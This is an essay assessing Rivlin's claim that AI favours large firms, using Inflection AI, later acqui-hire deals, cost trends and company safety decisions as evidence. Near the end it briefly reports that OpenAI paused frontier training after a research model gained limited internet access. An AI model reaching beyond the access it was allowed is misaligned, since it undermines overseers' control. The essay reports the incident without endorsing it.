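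The CMA decided that the deal was a merger but found no realistic prospect that it would substantially lessen competition. Pi was too small to put pressure on Copilot or ChatGPT, and Inflection seemed unlikely to become a serious rival later. Microsoft's staff regularly tracked other competitors in their internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection. Most of the competitors who gave evidence knew little about what Inflection offered.

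Microsoft had an interest in making Pi look weak, and Suleyman, who also gave evidence, worked for Microsoft by then. But the web figures and the competitors' answers also suggested that Pi was weak, which gives the founders' pessimism some support from outside the company. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was weak, so it could still block a similar deal with a stronger startup.

In the United States, some legal experts suggested within days that the deal might raise antitrust concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. The commission had not published a finding when the CMA cleared the deal.

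### Inflection without its founders

Inflection kept its name, its technology and Pi, and Hoffman stayed on as a director. Its new chief executive was Sean White, a former head of research and development at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. White turned the company towards business customers, who could use its models to build their own chatbots. Inflection kept Pi running, although Robison called it "soon-to-be-extinct". In August 2024 the company limited how many messages free users could send, to reduce the strain on its chips. It also let those users export their data. That November, White said Inflection would stop competing to build next-generation models.

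On July 21, 2026, Inflection returned to consumer products by announcing Inflection AI Labs, a programme of public experiments and research, and its first product, Pi Journeys (Inflection AI, 2026). This version of Pi is meant to help people through a stage of life, such as becoming a parent, caring for a relative or changing career, and it takes their contacts and relationships into account. Inflection also gave the original Pi a better memory and tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping. Under new leadership, the company has delivered a small part of what Suleyman promised at Pi's launch.

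The return to consumers is consistent with what White said in 2024. Inflection says that Pi now runs on "custom fine-tuned models". Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, which costs far less than building one of the largest models from scratch. The company did not say whose models it fine-tuned. It also gave no user numbers or prices, so it is too early to tell whether Pi covers its costs.

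The founders have moved further from the product. In March 2026 Nadella merged Microsoft's consumer and business Copilot teams under other executives, and Suleyman now runs the Superintelligence team, which develops Microsoft's own models. Kahn wrote that Nadella had stripped Suleyman of responsibility for consumer products. Microsoft disputes this and says Suleyman took an active part in the restructuring. A looser contract with OpenAI allows his team to train larger models, but he expects it to take two to three years to catch up with the leading labs. Simonyan joined Microsoft AI as chief scientist in 2024.

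Inflection still names Hoffman as a co-founder in its announcements. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, recorded on June 17, 2026, he said he would not stand for re-election to Microsoft's board and would leave at the end of the year. He wanted to spend his time as a founder again, at Manas AI, a drug discovery company he had co-founded.

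## What Rivlin concluded, and how it has held up

Rivlin concluded from his reporting that AI favours the largest technology companies and that safety comes a distant second to making money. Inflection is his main example of the first point, and he supports the second mostly with the histories of DeepMind, Google and OpenAI.

### The argument that AI favours giants

Rivlin's argument starts with a developer's needs, which he lists in his 2026 adaptation of the book as data, compute and talent. Google, Facebook or Microsoft could gather "bottomless reservoirs of data" that were out of reach for a dorm-room startup. Engineers used to accept a modest salary in return for shares that might bring a windfall. Those with AI experience still expected shares, but on top of signing bonuses and salaries that could exceed $1 million a year. In his short digest of the book, Rivlin puts the cost of training,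 fine-tuning and running the latest models at hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

Rivlin also concludes that the old dream of starting a company in a garage and growing into the next Google "may be over in the AI era". Microsoft, Google and Meta each had tens of billions of dollars in cash, while a startup had to keep raising money from investors. He told Fresh Air that the competition was almost "a race of attrition". Most people used chatbots free, and the companies kept overtaking one another, so chatbots were becoming a commodity and nobody knew how to make money from them. Google could afford to lose money for five years or more.

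Rivlin also quotes a founder who had given up on his own startup and didn't expect any consumer AI startup to succeed within five to ten years. Rivlin doesn't name him in the digest. The quotation directly follows the passage on Inflection, but that isn't enough to attribute it to Hoffman, Suleyman or Simonyan.

Rivlin doesn't think money guarantees success. "Never underestimate the ability of a giant to stumble over its own feet," he told Fresh Air. His example is Google's failure to release its own early chatbot, which he blames partly on layers of bureaucracy. OpenAI had less to lose and released its chatbot first. Rivlin's claim is about which companies can last, and it allows for a small company starting the AI race.

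### How well the premises hold

Data is the weakest of the three. Gil suggests in *AI: Startup Vs Incumbent Value* that large companies' private data mattered more in earlier waves of AI. He says this advantage may be fading because developers now start by training on the broader internet, which startups can use too.

The premise about talent and compute looks stronger. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in seed money for a startup called Discovery Loop, according to a Financial Times report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The company had hired 43 people, so the round came to about $28 million per hire. Inflection's seed round, which seemed enormous in 2022, was less than a fifth as large. Investors will still back a new company on this scale, but few founders have Dean's reputation.

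The giants can pay. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* lists 2025 operating profits of $129 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and $83 billion for Meta.

The spending may not pay off. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several estimates of what companies must earn to justify their investment in AI infrastructure. By those estimates, they need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030, five or six times what they earn from AI now. If the revenue doesn't arrive, the giants will have wasted a lot of money, though they could survive the loss more easily than a startup could.

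### The deals after Inflection

Several other startups handed their leaders and technology to larger companies after March 2024. In a letter to antitrust officials, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) described the biggest of these deals as "de facto mergers". A newsletter, *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, gives the sums for two smaller ones. Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026) sets out the terms of Nvidia's August 2026 deal, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) covers an offer by Google from the same month.

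| Date | Companies | Reported sum | What the larger company got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | A licence and the co-founders | *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era* |
| August 2024 | Amazon and Covariant (robotics) | $380 million | A licence, three founders and a quarter of the staff | *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era* |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI (data labelling) | Over $14 billion | A 49 percent stake and the chief executive | Warren and colleagues |
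| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf (coding) | $2.4 billion | A licence, two founders and the research team | Warren and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq (chips) | $20 billion | A licence, the founder and other staff | Warren and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Google and Mechanize | $1.5 billion (proposed) | Technology and staff | SiliconANGLE |
| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside (AI models) | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | A licence and the right to offer jobs to 109 staff | Dina |

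Amazon had also hired the founders and about two-thirds of the staff of Adept, another AI startup, in June 2024.

Talent and technology did flow to the giants, as Rivlin's argument implies they would. But the deals are weaker evidence that the cost of large models drove the startups to make them. Groq designs chips, Covariant worked on robots and Scale AI labels data, so none was trying to outspend Google on a chatbot. The companies left behind also fared differently from one another. Scale AI cut 200 jobs and lost Google, its largest customer. Poolside's three founders are staying, and investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion.

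Competition law is part of the explanation too. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested that companies had turned to these deals because the Biden administration was so tough on mergers, according to PYMNTS. Ferguson, who serves under Biden's successor, had a political reason to say so, but Robison had suspected the same motive in the Inflection deal. Large companies were buying promising startups long before generative AI, as Google did with DeepMind and Facebook with Instagram, so some of the deals in the table may be new only in their legal form.

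Elon Musk's xAI is a closer match for Rivlin's argument because it trains its own large models. It has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good'* (2026). SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). Even a founder as rich as Musk put his AI startup inside a bigger company, but he ran both, and SpaceX wasn't one of the companies Rivlin expected to dominate.

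### OpenAI and Anthropic

The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence against Rivlin's conclusion. Their combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That figure projects recent sales over a full year. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. For comparison, Meta took in $117 billion in the first half of the year.

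In March 2025 Rivlin told Fresh Air that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which had dominated technology in the 2010s, were increasingly dominating the 2020s as well. Two newcomers have since grown far larger than his remarks suggested they would.

They are unusual startups, though. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, Amazon and Google have both put money into Anthropic, and all three investors also supply computing. When OpenAI or Anthropic grows, these companies can profit as shareholders and again as suppliers. Warren and colleagues quote a warning from the Federal Trade Commission that such partnerships could lock in the dominance of large technology firms. Anthropic's filing for a share offering disclosed mounting compute commitments as well as explosive revenue growth, according to Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*

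But Microsoft and Nvidia also invested in Inflection, and it rented its computing from Microsoft. Backing from large tech companies therefore can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic grew while Inflection gave up. The obvious difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had products people paid for, which gave investors a reason to keep funding them. Their success confirms that leading models cost billions, but it contradicts the idea that a startup can't raise the money.

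The unnamed founder's ten-year forecast still has years to run. ChatGPT is already an exception if OpenAI counts as a startup. Anthropic is a poor counterexample because it depends heavily on coding, which is mostly done for work. The founder may still be right about smaller companies. Elizabeth Weil of Scribble Ventures, an investor quoted in *VCs discuss why most consumer AI startups still lack staying power*, called consumer AI's current state an "awkward teenage middle ground". Another investor, Chien, compared it to mobile phones in 2009 and 2010, which produced Uber and Airbnb. If that comparison holds, the forecast could prove wrong well before the ten years are up.

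### DeepSeek and the falling price of AI

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, challenged the premise that a good model has to be expensive. It announced that its model had cost only $6 million to train, compared with $100 million for GPT-4, according to Poole.

Rivlin replied that DeepSeek was well funded and had most likely built on American companies' breakthroughs. On Fresh Air he added that its chatbot was "cheaper but hardly cheap", and that American companies would use the same savings to build models ten times more powerful. But he conceded that DeepSeek gave hope to startups.

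The point about funding doesn't help Rivlin much, because DeepSeek's owner, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is rich but isn't one of the technology giants. A company outside his "ruling class" had built a competitive chatbot. His point about American research is better, since someone had to pay for the discoveries that DeepSeek used.

Costs have kept falling since. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

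This pattern helps followers more than leaders. Suppose a company spends heavily to build the first model that can do some task, and charges $1 per use. If prices kept falling at the early rate for a year, customers could then get the same result for little more than a cent. The leader has only a few months to recover its investment, while a follower content with last year's abilities pays the lower price.

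This is limited evidence, because the estimate covers only the cost of running a model, and Rivlin's argument is also about the cost of training one. The follower may also end up as the leader's customer. In Roodman and Bye's own example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a science exam in January 2025, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues from the same figures that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' models are getting cheaper as well as smarter.

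A company like Inflection could therefore now run a kind chatbot of 2023 quality very cheaply, but trying to build the most capable models, as Suleyman wanted to, is still expensive.

### Was Pi simply the wrong product?

Poole has a simpler explanation, that Inflection "fails in the market" and that OpenAI was one of the companies that "ate Inflection's lunch". Pi did less than ChatGPT by design, earned nothing and had no established product to bring it users. Gil argues that a startup usually needs a product ten times better than the incumbent's to overcome the incumbent's advantages in distribution, capital and existing products. Otherwise it has to find customers the incumbent can't serve. Pi had a better manner than its rivals, but the CMA's evidence suggests that this mattered little to most users.

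Comparisons with other companies suggest that the product matters a great deal. ChatGPT also started without Google's distribution and still succeeded, so a lack of distribution isn't enough to make a chatbot fail. Suleyman's experience with Copilot at Microsoft showed that money isn't enough to make one succeed.

Character.AI's history, by contrast, is what Rivlin would expect. Character.AI was more popular than Pi, measured by UK web visits, but its founders still left for Google five months after Inflection's left for Microsoft.

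*Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026) adds that people had seen Inflection as a formidable early entrant, not a struggling startup. That describes its reputation and funding better than its traffic. More usefully, the article points out that nobody can observe whether, without a deal, a startup in Inflection's position would have failed, changed direction or grown into a serious competitor.

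Rivlin's explanation and Poole's are compatible. The cost of large models determined how much money Inflection had to find each year, and Pi's weakness made that money hard to find. Rivlin can explain why a company with an unpopular free chatbot couldn't compete for long, but he needs Poole's explanation for why the chatbot was unpopular.

### Safety and the promises to DeepMind

Rivlin's case that safety lost out to money begins with DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. He says DeepMind's founders sold on the conditions that Google never use their AI for state surveillance or military purposes and that it create an independent ethics board. They had turned down a higher offer from Facebook because they distrusted its motto, "move fast and break things". OpenAI's founders showed a similar concern a year later by setting up a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

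Rivlin thinks that ChatGPT's success ended this period by setting off a rush for money. Hoffman called those who wanted to go as fast as possible, whatever the risks, "zoomers", as opposed to the more careful "bloomers". By early 2025, Rivlin writes, the zoomers had clearly won. He cites the AI summit in Paris that February, where US Vice President JD Vance said that building, not hand-wringing about safety, would win the AI race. The United States and the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration. Rivlin also writes that Google dropped its ban on military and surveillance uses at the start of 2025 and discontinued the ethics board.

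Rivlin is right that governments and companies had changed their priorities, but not every example shows them putting money ahead of safety. The military ban that Google dropped in 2025, which Poole also mentions, came from the AI principles it published in 2018, four years after it bought DeepMind. Dropping it went against the spirit of the founders' condition, but doesn't prove that Google broke the terms of the sale. Suleyman has admitted that the founders made many mistakes in setting up the ethics board, which suggests that its troubles began well before 2025. The British government said it had declined to sign the Paris declaration partly because it did too little about national security, a concern that zoomers would be unlikely to raise.

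His own account of Google complicates the argument further. Google held back its chatbot because a scandal could have hurt a very profitable business, so the desire for money made it more cautious. OpenAI, a startup with a mission of safety, released its chatbot first. Suleyman now makes a similar case for Microsoft. In a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg, quoted in a document from Movistar Plus+ (2025), he said that companies trusted Microsoft with their email and operating systems because it had been careful for 50 years. That reputation gives Microsoft a reason to avoid public embarrassment, but not necessarily to avoid dangers that customers can't see.

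### Power in few hands

Rivlin told Fresh Air that his biggest fear about AI may be "so much power in the hands of few people". This fear combines his two conclusions, because if only a few companies can afford the best models, a few executives decide how careful to be. He wanted more than "five people in a room" to make those decisions, and hoped historians and sociologists would be among them.

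Rivlin doesn't want to stop AI, and he thinks calls for a pause miss the point. He compares AI to the car, which brought freedom as well as pollution and tens of thousands of deaths a year. He would rather governments prepare for foreseeable harms, such as scams, surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. He praised President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. It required outsiders to try to make leading models misbehave and companies to share the results with the government.

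Releasing models openly would spread the power more widely, but Hoffman objects to that on safety grounds. He spent 11 years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, yet he told Rivlin that an open model is also available "to criminals and terrorists and rogue states". Anyone who worries about both concentrated power and misuse has to accept some of one to reduce the other, or else look to regulation.

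Two decisions in 2026 count against the claim that safety always comes a distant second. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay.

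Both companies gave up time in a close race, which a company that cared only about money probably wouldn't do. But the pauses were short, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The companies also chose for themselves when to stop and for how long, so Rivlin's worry about who decides remains.

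Inflection adds little to Rivlin's case about safety. Its founders gave up because they couldn't see how to pay for their plans, and there is no sign that they had weakened Pi's safeguards to attract users or investors. Pi's deliberate limits support Rivlin the most. Suleyman said they made Pi a little safer, and Pi probably had fewer users because of them, since people could get more from ChatGPT. But he also had commercial reasons for the limits, so Pi doesn't clearly show whether companies lose business by being cautious. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation was never really tested either, because Pi never made any profits for the directors to weigh against the public's interests.
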